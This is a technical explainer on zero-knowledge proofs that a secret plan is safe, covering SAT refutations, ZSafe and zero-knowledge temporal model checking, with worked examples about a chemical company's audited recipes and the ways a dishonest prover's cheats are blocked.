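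Realistic-sounding planning problems can exceed the limit. In *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert (2006) studied tasks from international planning competitions, including one about directing aircraft along taxiways. Some airport layouts require exponentially many moves, although Helmert constructed these from a sliding puzzle rather than real traffic. In five other domains, including satellite observations and planetary rovers, the shortest plans always have polynomial length.

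The limit on length excludes very little for the chemical company, since a laboratory could not carry out a billion-step recipe anyway. Classical planning is more seriously restricted by its requirement that every action have exactly one result, which rules out a recipe that must stay safe even if a pump fails at an unknown moment. A proof that such a recipe works must cover every possible failure, which can take the problem beyond NP even when the recipe is short.

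*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents zero-knowledge proofs for logical formulas that can include "for every" as well as "there is". One intended use is for an AI company to convince a client that it has a plan that works whatever the environment does. In tests on a block-stacking puzzle, the time rose from 6 seconds for a plan length of one to 1,106 seconds for five. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which of two methods handled the longer cases. The methods in these tests prove formulas false, so the times may be for showing that no plan of a given length exists.

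### From "a plan exists" to "this committed plan is safe"

Anyone can see that the lid task has a solution, so a proof that a plan exists gives no new information. The same would be true of a proof that some safe recipe exists for a common drug ingredient. Corrêa and colleagues' soundness argument covers only the case where a prover claims to have a plan for an unsolvable task.

The protocol is probably also a proof of knowledge. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, uses Schnorr's protocol as an example of such a proof. Schnorr's prover has a secret x, picks a random r and answers a challenge c with r + cx. Answers to two different challenges with the same r reveal x. Similarly, the answers to every possible question about one round's commitments would reveal the disguise and all the steps, and hence the plan. But this could be any plan that reaches the goal,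 and the prover could even use a different one in each round.

An audit of the chemical company would need two additions to Corrêa and colleagues' result. One is a rule against dangerous intermediate states. Suppose the lid task also has an action a<sub>3</sub> that opens the lid and has no preconditions. The plan "close, heat, open, close" opens a hot vessel, but it reaches the goal and ends with the lid closed, so the original protocol would accept it.

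The company could fix this without changing the protocol by publishing a stricter task, in which a<sub>3</sub> requires the vessel to be cold. Every valid plan would then avoid the dangerous state. For more complicated rules, it might need several versions of an action, each with preconditions that guarantee a different way of obeying the rule.

The other addition is a link to the commitment the company published before the draw. The protocol creates new commitments in every round, and none of them refers to the published one.

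A general-purpose proof system could cover both additions at once. For each step t, the company fills in four bits, u<sub>0</sub> to u<sub>3</sub>, which stand for doing nothing, closing the lid, heating and opening the lid. x<sub>t</sub> records whether the lid is open after the step, and y<sub>t</sub> records whether the vessel is hot.

| Rule for each step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Every choice is 0 or 1 | u² − u = 0, for each of the four bits |
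| The plan uses exactly one action | u<sub>0</sub> + u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + u<sub>3</sub> = 1 |
| Heating requires a closed lid | u<sub>2</sub>x<sub>t−1</sub> = 0 |
| The lid moves only if an action moves it | x<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t−1</sub>(1 − u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>3</sub>) + u<sub>3</sub> |
| The vessel becomes hot only by heating, and then stays hot | y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub>(1 − y<sub>t−1</sub>) |
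| The vessel is never both hot and open | x<sub>t</sub>y<sub>t</sub> = 0 |

That makes nine equations per step. A four-step plan needs 36, plus two for the initial state and one for the goal. In the dangerous plan, the lid is open and the vessel is hot after the third step, so the last equation in the table would read 1 = 0 and the proof would fail.

The company must also prove that the same bits, together with its secret random string, open the commitment it published before the draw. As with the toy plan of three heat settings, this part could easily need the most constraints.

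The requirement to reach the goal is worth keeping even in an audit that is only about safety. Without it, a plan that does nothing for four steps would pass, and the company could use idle plans instead of failing ones as an excuse to redraw until it got the plan it wanted.

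## Secret programs and chip designs proved safe by logic

Engineers who check software and computer chips cannot predict every input, just as the chemical company cannot predict when a pump might fail. So they often write a logical formula that describes a run in which something goes wrong, then prove that the formula has no solution. Since 2022, cryptographers have published several ways to check such proofs in zero knowledge.

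### Safety as a formula with no solution

Consider a small plan with three true-or-false variables: p means that the pump has failed, h that the heater is on, and o that the vessel overheats. The plan includes a rule that the heater switches off if the pump fails. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", four clauses describe an accident under this plan:

| Clause | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
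| ¬p ∨ ¬h | If the pump has failed, the heater is off | The plan |
| ¬o ∨ h | The vessel overheats only if the heater is on | The world model |
| ¬o ∨ p | The vessel overheats only if the pump has failed | The world model |
| o | The vessel overheats | The opposite of the safety specification |

A solution would give the variables values that make all four clauses true and describe an accident that the plan allows. If there is no solution, the formula is unsatisfiable and the plan is safe under this world model. Without the plan's rule, there would be a solution in which the pump has failed, the heater is on and the vessel overheats.

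Three variables have only eight combinations of values, but 50 variables have about a quadrillion. A resolution refutation avoids trying them all. It repeatedly takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and combines what is left of them. "A or v" and "B or not v" together imply "A or B", because A must hold if v is false and B must hold if v is true. For the plan above, the refutation takes four steps:

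1. o and ¬o ∨ h give h.
2. o and ¬o ∨ p give p.
3. p and ¬p ∨ ¬h give ¬h.
4. h and ¬h leave nothing, which is a contradiction.

The refutation can serve as the plan's safety certificate. Programs called SAT solvers can search for a refutation. Some unsatisfiable formulas have no short refutations of this kind, but solvers often find short ones for practical problems.

### Checking a refutation without seeing it

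Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, introduced a practical way to check a refutation while keeping its steps secret. For example, they suggested that a firm that analyses other people's software could prove that a public program is safe without showing the intermediate clauses, which might give away the firm's methods.

Their protocol turns each clause into a polynomial. It first assigns a number to every variable and every negation, so that the two always add up to 1. In the pump example, p could be 2 and ¬p would then be −1, while h could be 3 and ¬h would be −2. The polynomial for a clause equals zero at the numbers of its members and nowhere else:

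- p becomes X − 2.
- ¬h becomes X + 2.
- ¬p ∨ ¬h becomes (X + 1)(X + 2).

Step 3 of the refutation combined p with ¬p ∨ ¬h to get ¬h. This is valid if the first clause contains nothing except p and members of the result, and the second contains nothing except ¬p and members of the result. In polynomials, the company has to supply secret multipliers W and W′ for which:

W × (X − 2) = (X + 2)(X − 2)

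W′ × (X + 1)(X + 2) = (X + 2)(X + 1)

Here W = X + 2 and W′ = 1. Suppose the company cheats by claiming that the same two clauses directly give a contradiction, which has the polynomial 1. It would need W′ × (X + 1)(X + 2) = X + 1. No W′ satisfies this, because at X = −2 the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

The auditor sees only commitments to these polynomials. To test an equation, the auditor picks a random value of X, and the company proves that the two sides agree there. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. Luo and colleagues use a number system with 2<sup>128</sup> elements, so even for clauses with 1,000 members, a false equation has less than a one in 10<sup>35</sup> chance of passing.

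The company must also show that each step uses clauses from the original formula or from earlier steps. It stores commitments to all the clauses in a numbered list and fetches two for each step without revealing their positions. A check at the end confirms that every fetched clause matches the list.

The auditor learns the number of steps and the width, which is the largest number of members in any clause. Revealing the width makes the method much faster for large formulas. For a refutation with 3,000 steps and about 33,000 possible clause members, a version that hid the width took more than 80 seconds, and the polynomial version took about 20 seconds at a width of 400.

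#### Times and limits

Luo and colleagues tested the protocol on machines with 64 GB of memory. Proofs about Linux and Windows device drivers took less than five minutes each, although they covered only a limited number of passes through each loop. Proofs about programs that calculate with decimals took longer. One refutation with 481,000 steps and a width of 198 took 32 minutes, and another with 64,000 steps and a width of 2,887 took just over three hours. The protocol ran out of memory on a refutation with 600,000 steps and a width of 1,047.

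The protocol is interactive, so the company and the auditor must both be online while it runs. The auditor holds a secret key that stops the company from changing its commitments. Anyone who knew the key could fake a record of the session, so the record convinces only the auditor. If a regulator acted as auditor for the 1,000 plans, the neighbours would still have to take the regulator's word, but the regulator could not leak the recipes because it would never see them.

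*ZK-ProVer* (Ke, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers a non-interactive alternative for checking programs in this way. With such a proof, the neighbours would not need to rely on the regulator.

### When the plan is part of the formula

In the 2022 protocol, both sides know the formula and only the refutation is secret. But the chemical company needs to hide part of the formula, because the clause ¬p ∨ ¬h comes from its secret plan. It could easily put that clause in a commitment, but the auditor would then not know what the company had refuted.

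A company whose recipe leaves the heater on could exploit this by adding two clauses, z and ¬z, where z is a made-up variable. The clauses contradict each other, so the refutation takes one step and has nothing to do with the recipe. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not cover how to link a formula to a secret program.

Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, address this problem for chip designs. A seller wants to prove that a secret circuit always gives the same outputs as a public reference design. They split the formula into a secret part, which describes the circuit, and a public part, which describes a difference between the two sets of outputs. Besides the refutation, the protocol checks three things:

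- The public part correctly describes the reference design and the comparison.
- The secret part has a solution of its own, which rules out tricks such as z and ¬z.
- The two parts share no variables except the circuit's inputs and outputs.

These conditions would probably not be enough for a secret plan. Suppose the company puts the clause ¬p, "the pump has not failed", in the secret part and presents it as part of the recipe, even though a recipe cannot determine whether the pump fails. The clause has a solution and uses only a variable that both parts share. It also contradicts the public clauses o and ¬o ∨ p, so the refutation succeeds.

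A dishonest chip seller could apparently try the same trick by restricting the inputs to those on which a faulty circuit works. The buyer could discover this when the seller opens the commitments at the end of the sale, but the chemical company may never open the commitments to its 999 unused plans.

The company can avoid the problem by making all the rules public and hiding only the plan's settings. Let b mean that the recipe includes the heater cut-out. The public rule is then ¬b ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬h, which means that if the recipe includes the cut-out and the pump has failed, the heater is off. The company commits to one secret clause and proves that it is either b or ¬b. Combining b with the public rule gives ¬p ∨ ¬h, and the refutation continues as before. A full recipe would need many such settings for its reagents, quantities and temperatures.

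Luo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for secret programs, in which each hidden instruction would come from a public list of correctly modelled instructions.

### Why arithmetic is difficult in pure logic

The size of a design is a poor guide to how long its proof will take. Shen and colleagues tested 37 small circuits and found that a circuit for adding two 10-bit numbers took about 6 seconds. Multiplication was much harder:

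| Size of the numbers multiplied | Clauses in the secret circuit | Steps in the refutation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 24 | 199 | 1.2 seconds |
| 3 bits | 101 | 1,970 | 5 seconds |
| 4 bits | 246 | 16,250 | 53 seconds |
| 5 bits | 436 | 100,619 | 7 minutes |
| 6 bits | 683 | 667,234 | 69 minutes |

Adding each of the last two bits multiplied the time by eight to ten. If that continued, multiplying two 8-bit numbers would take three to five days. A faster version of the protocol merges groups of steps and cuts the 6-bit time to 24 minutes, but it reveals how many steps are in each group.

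This matters for the chemical company because calculating reaction rates involves multiplying quantities such as concentrations. If the company knows all the quantities, it can simulate the recipe directly in constraints, where a multiplication may need only one equation. A refutation is useful when some values are unknown, but it has to cover every combination of those values. The company should therefore use logic for events such as pump failures and ordinary arithmetic for everything it can calculate.

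Richer logics can reduce the difficulty. *ZKSMT*, by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, extends the approach to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines true-or-false logic with rules for things such as numbers. With rules for whole numbers, a proof can go from "a is at most 60" and "b is at most 20" to "a + b is at most 80" without breaking either number into bits. Their system is a virtual machine, a simulated processor that checks the proof in zero knowledge.

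Another system, zkPi (2024), handles proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that computers can check. Lean can express far more than SMT, including general theorems about a world model. But its rules are more complicated, so a zero-knowledge system has more to check at each step. Berrang and colleagues say zero-knowledge proofs are still rarely used in formal verification.

### ZSafe

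The circuits that Shen and colleagues tested have no memory, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Most chips have memory and may run indefinitely, so a formula that covers 50 steps cannot rule out an accident at step 51.

Engineers usually solve this with an inductive invariant, a condition that remains true however long the system runs. In the earlier example of a vessel with a lid, "the vessel is not both hot and open" is an invariant if heating requires a closed lid and opening the lid requires a cold vessel. Proving safety with an invariant takes three checks:

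1. The starting state satisfies the invariant.
2. If a state satisfies the invariant, so does every state that can come next.
3. No state that satisfies the invariant is dangerous.

Each check can be done by showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. For the second check, the formula describes a step from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that does not. Some chip-checking tools already produce this type of evidence. Yu, Biere and Heljanko (2021) convert the results of one common method into a circuit with a simple invariant, which a separate program can check (*Progress in Certifying Hardware Model Checking Results*).

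*ZSafe* (Liu, Parker and Luo, 2026) describes a system that lets a chip designer prove in zero knowledge that a secret design is safe. The paper appeared in October 2026 at OOPSLA, a conference on programming languages and software. The system has three main parts.

#### Tying the formula to the design

The first part is a way to encode the secret design, with constraints that tie the design to its formula. This addresses the weakness that could be exploited using the clauses z and ¬z.

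The standard translation gives each gate in a circuit its own small group of clauses. An AND gate, whose output c is true only if both inputs a and b are true, becomes a ∨ ¬c, b ∨ ¬c and ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c. For any values of a and b, some value of c satisfies all three. So if a formula contains only such groups, each gate sets its own output, and the gates form no loops, the formula cannot restrict the inputs or contradict itself. A binding that enforced this structure would also prevent the trick of declaring that the pump has not failed.

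#### Checking implications at random

The second part checks that one logical statement implies another, as the second invariant check requires. To prove this by refutation, the designer would normally have to negate the invariant and translate the result into clauses. Multiplying out the negation of 20 clauses with three members each would produce about 3.5 billion clauses. The usual translation avoids this by adding new variables, but the designer would then have to prove in zero knowledge that the translation was correct.

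Liu and colleagues avoid the work of translation by using a probabilistic check. Such checks use random challenges that a false claim is very unlikely to pass. As a simple example, the 2022 protocol compares two polynomials at a random value of X.

#### Sharing work between related checks

The third part is a method for proving several related formulas unsatisfiable by using the structure they share. This can help with the three invariant checks, for example, because they all involve the same invariant. Committing to it once for all three would avoid repeated work and stop the designer from using different invariants for different checks.

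#### Results

Liu and colleagues tested ZSafe on 69 designs adapted from the benchmarks of the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition. The largest had 300,000 gates. ZSafe proved 90% of the designs safe within an hour.

These designs are far larger than the circuits Shen and colleagues tested. In their tests, one small component of the AES encryption standard took 83 minutes, or 29 minutes with the faster version. But the two systems prove different things, so the comparison does not show which is more efficient. The multiplication results suggest that a chemical world model with fewer than 300,000 gates could take much longer than an hour. The company would also have to find an invariant or a refutation for each plan.

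The company has less to hide and bind with a chemical plan than with a chip design, because the world model is public and only the plan's settings are secret. The refutation may be just as long, though. A recipe also ends after a fixed number of steps, so the company could write out all 50 steps in one formula and might not need an invariant.

### The cost for 1,000 plans

If each plan took an hour, the whole set would take 1,000 machine-hours, which is about 42 days on one machine or 10 hours on 100 machines. The company has to finish before the draw, so it would have to wait at least that long between fixing the set and choosing a plan.

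An hour per plan is only a rough guide. If the plans behaved like the ZSafe benchmarks, about 900 would take an hour or less and about 100 would take longer. The company could replace the slow plans before it published its commitments. That would favour plans with simple safety arguments, which may be desirable. But it could also exclude good plans whose safety is harder to prove.

Keeping the length of each refutation secret would take more time. With the 2022 protocol, the company would have to pad every refutation to the same number of steps and the same width. If most plans needed 20 minutes but one needed three hours, padding them all to three hours would bring the total to about 3,000 hours. The company could reduce this by sorting the plans into a few size groups, but outsiders would learn each plan's group.

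An interactive protocol would also keep the auditor's machines busy for as long as the company's. Shen and colleagues say the connection must run at about 100 megabits per second. At that rate, an hour-long session would transfer about 45 GB, and 1,000 such sessions about 45 TB.

#### Could the plans share a proof?

ZSafe shares work between related checks on one design. Nobody appears to have tested whether similar sharing would help with 1,000 different plans, but the pump example suggests it could.

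The public clauses in that example are ¬b ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬h, ¬o ∨ h, ¬o ∨ p and o. Four resolution steps derive ¬b from these clauses alone, so for every plan, the vessel can overheat only if the recipe has no heater cut-out. A plan that includes the cut-out then needs one more step, from b and ¬b to a contradiction. Separate refutations for 1,000 such plans would take 5,000 steps, while deriving ¬b once and reusing it would take 1,004.

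The saving for real recipes would depend on how much of each refutation follows from the world model alone. If that share is s and each plan takes an hour by itself, the total for 1,000 plans is s + 1,000(1 − s) hours:

| Share of the work common to all plans | Total machine-hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 50% | About 500 |
| 90% | About 101 |
| 99% | About 11 |

This estimate assumes that sharing adds no work. Sharing reduces the number of steps, and the batching methods described earlier could bring further savings by reducing the cryptographic work for each remaining step.

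The common part uses only public clauses, so the company could publish it for anyone to check, without a zero-knowledge proof. However, the results the company chose to publish might give clues about the plans. A result about what happens below −40 °C, for instance, would suggest that some recipes get that cold.

Plans that use different reagents and reactions may have little in common, and a result general enough to cover all of them may be much harder to prove than a result about one plan. Sharing would work best for 1,000 slight variations on one recipe, but such a set defeats the purpose of the draw. With a more varied set, the company could still save some work by grouping similar plans and proving a common result for each group.

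## Secret systems checked against temporal rules

Some safety rules require that something eventually happens. Suppose a recipe tells the laboratory's control software to pause until the vessel cools to 40 °C, then add more reagent. If the cooling system fails, the software might pause forever with a half-finished reaction in the vessel. The kind of invariant ZSafe uses might not rule this out, because it describes one moment at a time and every moment of the pause may look harmless.

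Zero-knowledge model checking, a method from Berrang and colleagues, can handle temporal rules. Model checking proves that every possible run of a system obeys a rule, but outsiders normally have to see the system to be convinced. In this method the system stays secret, and only the rule and a safety certificate are public. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, partly funded the work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

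To use the method, the company has to treat each plan as a controller that runs in steps. At any moment the controller is in some state, such as "heating" or "waiting, with 20 seconds left". The plan determines which states the controller can start in and which steps it can take from each state. A run can go on indefinitely.

### A rule against waiting forever

Berrang and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always from now on" and F means "at some point". FG Wait means that at some point the controller starts to wait and never stops, so ¬FG Wait is the rule that every wait must end.

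The main example is the handshake two computers use to open a connection. One computer sends a message and waits a random time, between 0 and 63 units, for a reply. If none comes, it tries again, waiting up to 127 units, and then a third time, waiting up to 255. If the third attempt also fails, it gives up.

The safety certificate is a ranking function, which gives each state a number that limits how much more waiting can follow. If a attempts have failed so far and d units of time are left, the number is 513 − 256a + d:

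| Attempt | Failed attempts, a | Time left, d | Ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 to 63 | 513 to 576 |
| Second | 1 | 0 to 127 | 257 to 384 |
| Third | 2 | 0 to 255 | 1 to 256 |

Each unit of waiting lowers the value by one. When the first attempt runs out of time, the value is 513, and the second attempt starts at 384 or less. When the second runs out, the value is 257, and the third starts at 256 or less. So the value falls at every step of the wait. A whole number can't fall forever without dropping below zero, so the wait must end, even if the other computer never replies. The value doesn't have to equal the time remaining. It starts as high as 576, though the longest possible wait is about 450 units.

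A ranking function can also give a state the value infinity, which marks it as one that the controller must never reach. A valid certificate has to meet three conditions:

1. Every starting state has a finite value.
2. No step from a state with a finite value leads to a higher value.
3. Every step that counts towards breaking the rule lowers the value.

To determine which steps count, the method translates the opposite of the rule into a small public machine, called a Büchi automaton, that runs alongside the controller. For the handshake, this automaton has two states. It can move to the second state at any time, to mark the possible start of an endless wait, but it can stay there only while the controller is waiting. Each step it spends there counts. If no run can contain infinitely many such steps, no run breaks the rule.

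An invariant is a simple case of a ranking function that assigns 0 to every state satisfying the invariant and infinity to every other state. The method can therefore also prove that the vessel is never both hot and open.

### Listing every forbidden step

Berrang and colleagues offer two schemes. The explicit-state scheme suits controllers with few enough states to list. Suppose the rule is that a controller must eventually stop. The controller has three states, and the company publishes a rank for each: 2 for "adding reagent", 1 for "waiting" and 0 for "stopped".

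Three states allow nine possible steps, if staying in the same state counts as a step. Five of them would violate the certificate:

- Staying in "adding" or staying in "waiting" would not lower the rank.
- Going from "waiting" back to "adding" would raise it.
- Leaving "stopped" for either of the other states would raise it too.

Anyone can make this list, because it depends only on public information. The company then has to show that its secret controller takes none of the five forbidden steps. The company numbers the nine steps and chooses a polynomial p that equals 1 at the number of every step the controller can take and 0 at the others. It commits to p and proves that p is zero at all five forbidden numbers. If the controller could wait forever in the same state, p would equal 1 at one of those five numbers.

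One short proof can cover all the forbidden numbers because if p is zero at e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>5</sub>, then (X − e<sub>1</sub>)(X − e<sub>2</sub>)…(X − e<sub>5</sub>) divides it exactly. The company computes the quotient, and the auditor checks the division at a single point that nobody knows. This check requires a KZG commitment, which relies on public values that a setup procedure generates from the secret point. Anyone who kept the point could fake proofs, so the people who run the setup have to destroy it.

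A second polynomial covers the starting states in the same way. The whole proof is two elements of a cryptographic group, however many states there are. But the company's work grows with the square of the number of states, since 1,000 states allow a million possible steps. Timers make this worse, because a countdown from 60 seconds needs a separate state for each second.

### Controllers with too many states to list

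The symbolic scheme describes a controller with a short list of guarded commands, each with a condition and an update. One command might be "if the time left is at least 1, reduce it by 1", which works for a countdown from 10 seconds or 10,000. The variables must be whole numbers, and the conditions and updates must be linear, so a command can add variables or multiply them by constants but can't multiply two variables.

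#### Showing that no bad step exists

The scheme turns the certificate's conditions into obligations, each of which claims that some set of inequalities has no solution. For the countdown, let d be the time left before a step and d′ the time left after it. The secret command includes the inequality

d′ − d ≤ −1

A step would break the certificate if the time left did not fall. That is the public inequality

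d − d′ ≤ 0

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so no step of this command can break the certificate.

Sometimes the company has to multiply the inequalities by suitable numbers before adding them. Suppose the controller at least halves the time left at each step, so that 2d′ − d ≤ 0, and does so only while −d ≤ −1. Doubling the public inequality and then adding all three gives 0 ≤ −1. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, even in fractions. The multipliers are called a Farkas witness and are easy to check.

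In general, the company has to prove two conditions about its multipliers:

A<sup>T</sup>λ + G<sup>T</sup>μ = 0 and b<sup>T</sup>λ + h<sup>T</sup>μ ≤ −1

Here A and b are the coefficients and limits of the secret inequalities, G and h are those of the public ones, and λ and μ are the multipliers. The equation means all the variables cancel, and the inequality means the remainder is a contradiction. In the countdown, both multipliers are 1, b is −1 and h is 0. The company keeps the multipliers secret along with A and b, and uses zero-knowledge proofs for matrix multiplication to show that the sums are right.

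An honest company can still fail to find a witness. For example, no whole number satisfies 2x = 1, but the fraction ½ does, so Farkas' lemma gives no contradiction. The prototype also caps the multipliers, at about 4 billion in the tests. In either case, the company would have to rewrite the plan or look for a different ranking function.

#### Keeping the multipliers from going negative

Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so negative multipliers can produce false contradictions. For example, x ≤ 3 and −x ≤ −2 are both true when x is between 2 and 3. If a cheating company multiplied both by −1 without reversing them, it would get −x ≤ −3 and x ≤ 2, which add up to 0 ≤ −1.

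The company must therefore give a range proof for each multiplier. Berrang and colleagues use Bulletproofs, a range-proof method whose proof size grows only with the logarithm of the number of values covered.

Bulletproofs works with commitments to single numbers, but the multiplication proofs work with commitments to whole matrices, so the company must also prove that both contain the same numbers. Otherwise, it could run the range proof on nonnegative multipliers and use negative ones in the sums. To prove that the numbers match, it treats each set as the coefficients of a polynomial and compares the two polynomials at a random point.

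#### Folding without hiding errors

A realistic controller can have thousands of obligations, so the scheme can combine them into one before proving the multiplications. It multiplies each obligation by a different power of a random number r, and a bad choice of powers would let the company cheat.

Suppose the company has to prove three products: 2 × 3 = 6, 4 × 5 = 20 and 1 × 7 = 7. With the powers r<sup>0</sup>, r<sup>1</sup> and r<sup>2</sup>, the folded product is

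(2 + 4r + r<sup>2</sup>)(3 + 5r + 7r<sup>2</sup>)

The r<sup>2</sup> term should come to 37, with 20 from 4 × 5 and 17 from the mixed products 2 × 7 and 1 × 3. The company supplies both parts. It could claim that 4 × 5 = 25 and that the mixed products add up to 12. The total would still be 37, so the check would succeed for every value of r. The company could fake products this way to make a useless Farkas witness look valid, and a controller that can wait forever would pass.

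With the exponents 0, 1 and 3, only the product 4 × 5 contributes to the r<sup>2</sup> term, because the mixed products appear in the r, r<sup>3</sup> and r<sup>4</sup> terms. The false claim then leaves an error of 5r<sup>2</sup> that no mixed product can cancel.

The problem arises whenever one exponent lies halfway between two others, as 1 lies between 0 and 2. Three such numbers form a three-term arithmetic progression. To avoid them, Berrang and colleagues suggest writing the whole numbers from 0 upward in binary and reading the digits in base 3, which gives 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13 and so on. Doubling any of these numbers gives only the base-3 digits 0 and 2, but adding two different ones always gives at least one digit 1, so the two results can never be equal.

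For 2,847 obligations, the chance that a random r hides an error is then below about one in 10<sup>70</sup>. As in Nova, the company has to commit to the mixed products before it learns r.

The gaps between exponents add work, because the company has to commit to the mixed products at every power where they occur. Folding all 2,847 obligations together could produce up to about 530,000 such powers, each requiring four commitments. Folding in batches of 200 would bring the number of powers below 100,000, but the company would need 15 sets of multiplication proofs instead of one. The range proofs can't be folded this way, because a folded multiplier looks like a random number and would fail any range check.

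### What a secret model can leave out

The schemes prove that the committed controller obeys the rule, but not that it does anything. In the explicit-state scheme, the company could commit to a polynomial that is zero everywhere, which describes a controller with no steps. In the symbolic scheme, it could write commands with contradictory conditions, such as "if d is at most 0 and at least 1". These commands never run, so they can't break a rule. This resembles the trick of adding z and ¬z to a secret formula, except that here the proof is sound, because an empty plan does obey the rule.

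Like idle plans in classical planning, empty plans would give the company an excuse to redraw. To prevent this, the company would also have to prove that every state the controller can reach has a next step. For the three-state controller, it could prove that every value of p is 0 or 1, and that the values for the steps out of each state add up to at least 1.

The company could also leave out events that the controller doesn't decide, just as it could hide the clause "the pump has not failed" in a secret formula. If a secret model of the handshake contained only runs in which a reply arrives immediately, the proof would be easy but worthless.

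The remedy is again to publish the world model and hide only the plan. Berrang and colleagues hide the whole system, including how its surroundings behave. But each obligation in the symbolic scheme already has a public part, which could probably include the inequalities that describe the vessel and the cooling system.

### Results

Berrang and colleagues tested a prototype on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory, with a time limit of two hours. Besides the handshake, they used a model of DHCP, the protocol by which a device requests a network address, and a scheduler that gives processes turns. Every rule they tested required something to happen eventually. For DHCP, the device eventually had to get a correct configuration or report failure.

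| Model | States | Explicit-state scheme | Obligations | Symbolic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake, first wait up to 8 units | About 780 | 57 s to list, 6 s to prove | 260 | 1 min to prove, 10 s to check |
| DHCP, short waits | About 3,600 | 31 min to list, 1 min to prove | 2,847 | 25 min to prove, 3 min to check |
| Handshake, first wait up to 64 units | About 6,200 | 65 min to list, then out of memory | 260 | 1 min to prove, 10 s to check |
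| DHCP, long waits | About 2 million | Not feasible | 2,847 | 25 min to prove, 3 min to check |
| Scheduler, 4 processes | About 320 | 1 min to list, under 1 s to prove | 13,746 | 68 min to prove, 8 min to check |
| Scheduler, 5 processes | About 1,200 | 33 min to list, 12 s to prove | 38,427 | Out of memory |

The explicit-state scheme worked on models with up to about 3,600 states (2<sup>11.8</sup>). It spent most of its time listing the forbidden steps rather than on cryptography. For a DHCP model with about 19,000 states, it reached the time limit before it finished the list.

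The symbolic scheme took the same time for 3,600 DHCP states as for 2 million (2<sup>20.9</sup>), because longer waits add states but no commands. Its running time depends on the number of obligations, which grows in proportion to the number of commands and with the square of the number of cases in the ranking function. The five-process scheduler has few states but 38,427 obligations. The explicit-state scheme handled it, while the symbolic scheme ran out of memory.

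A controller for a chemical vessel may resemble the DHCP model more than the scheduler, since much of it would be timers, retries and limits. But nobody appears to have tried the method on chemistry, and a model with many interacting quantities could need far more obligations.

### The cost of 1,000 controllers

If each of the 1,000 plans were as complex as the larger DHCP model, the symbolic scheme would need about 417 machine-hours to prove them all. Finding the Farkas witnesses, at 43 seconds per plan, would add about 12 hours. The whole job would take about 18 days on one machine like the one in the tests, or just over four hours on 100 of them.

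The auditor would need 50 hours on a similar machine. Because the proofs are files rather than live sessions, several auditors could divide them up, or start checking before the company has finished proving the rest. Neighbours without such a machine would have to wait longer or rely on someone else's check. Berrang and colleagues note that a general proof system such as Groth16 could prove the same obligations with constant-size proofs that are quick to check, but the prover would have to do more work.

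Simpler plans would take much less time. At the handshake's rate of one minute per proof, the company could prove the set in about 17 hours, and the auditor could check it in about three.

Folding all 1,000 plans together would take more work than folding them separately. Each DHCP plan requires about 8 million pairwise products on its own, or 8 billion for the whole set. A single fold of all 2.8 million obligations would require about 8 trillion. A method that folds in pairs, like Nova, would scale better but needs several rounds.

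However, the plans could share a ranking function. In the explicit-state scheme, they would then also share the list of forbidden steps, so the company would have to make it only once. For 1,000 plans the size of the smaller DHCP model, making the list would take half an hour and proving would take about 17 hours. Making a separate list for each plan would take more than 500 hours, before any proving.

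### What the rule and certificate reveal

Outsiders can learn about a plan from its public ranking function. The handshake's ranking function covers only a = 0, 1 and 2, so anyone can see that the controller makes at most three attempts. The function drops by 256 after each failure, so no retry can wait longer than 255 units. Outsiders can also infer the number of attempts from the number of obligations, which is 217 for two attempts, 260 for three and 303 for four.

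In the extreme case, only one secret fits the public information, which can easily happen with a small controller. Suppose outsiders know that the three-state controller has exactly one next step from each state. There are 27 such controllers, but only two agree with the published ranks. In both, "waiting" leads to "stopped" and "stopped" leads to itself, but "adding" can lead to either "waiting" or "stopped". If a second public rule requires the controller to wait before it stops, only one controller is left.

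More controllers fit the ranks when the controller is larger. With 50 states ranked from 0 to 49 and one next step from each, about 6 × 10<sup>62</sup> would fit. Outsiders could dismiss most of them as chemically pointless, though, so this number is only a rough guide to how much remains secret.

The company could also publish a looser certificate. The formula 10,000 − 1,000a + d, with up to ten attempts, would work for the handshake too, and would reveal only that there are at most ten attempts and that no retry waits 1,000 units or more. If the same formula fitted all 1,000 plans, readers could not use it to tell the plans apart. The company would also have to pad every plan to the same number of commands so that the obligation counts matched. This padding would increase proving time.

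#### New rules reveal more

Repeated proofs against different rules can expose a secret step by step. Suppose the longest pause in one plan is 300 seconds, and outsiders know only that it is between 1 and 1,024. A regulator asks the company to prove that the pause never exceeds a certain limit, then changes the limit each time:

| Limit | Can the company prove it? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
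| 512 seconds | Yes | 1 to 512 |
| 256 seconds | No | 257 to 512 |
| 384 seconds | Yes | 257 to 384 |
| 320 seconds | Yes | 257 to 320 |
| 288 seconds | No | 289 to 320 |

Five more questions would identify the exact number. A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the company may have failed to find a certificate, but outsiders could still make a good guess.

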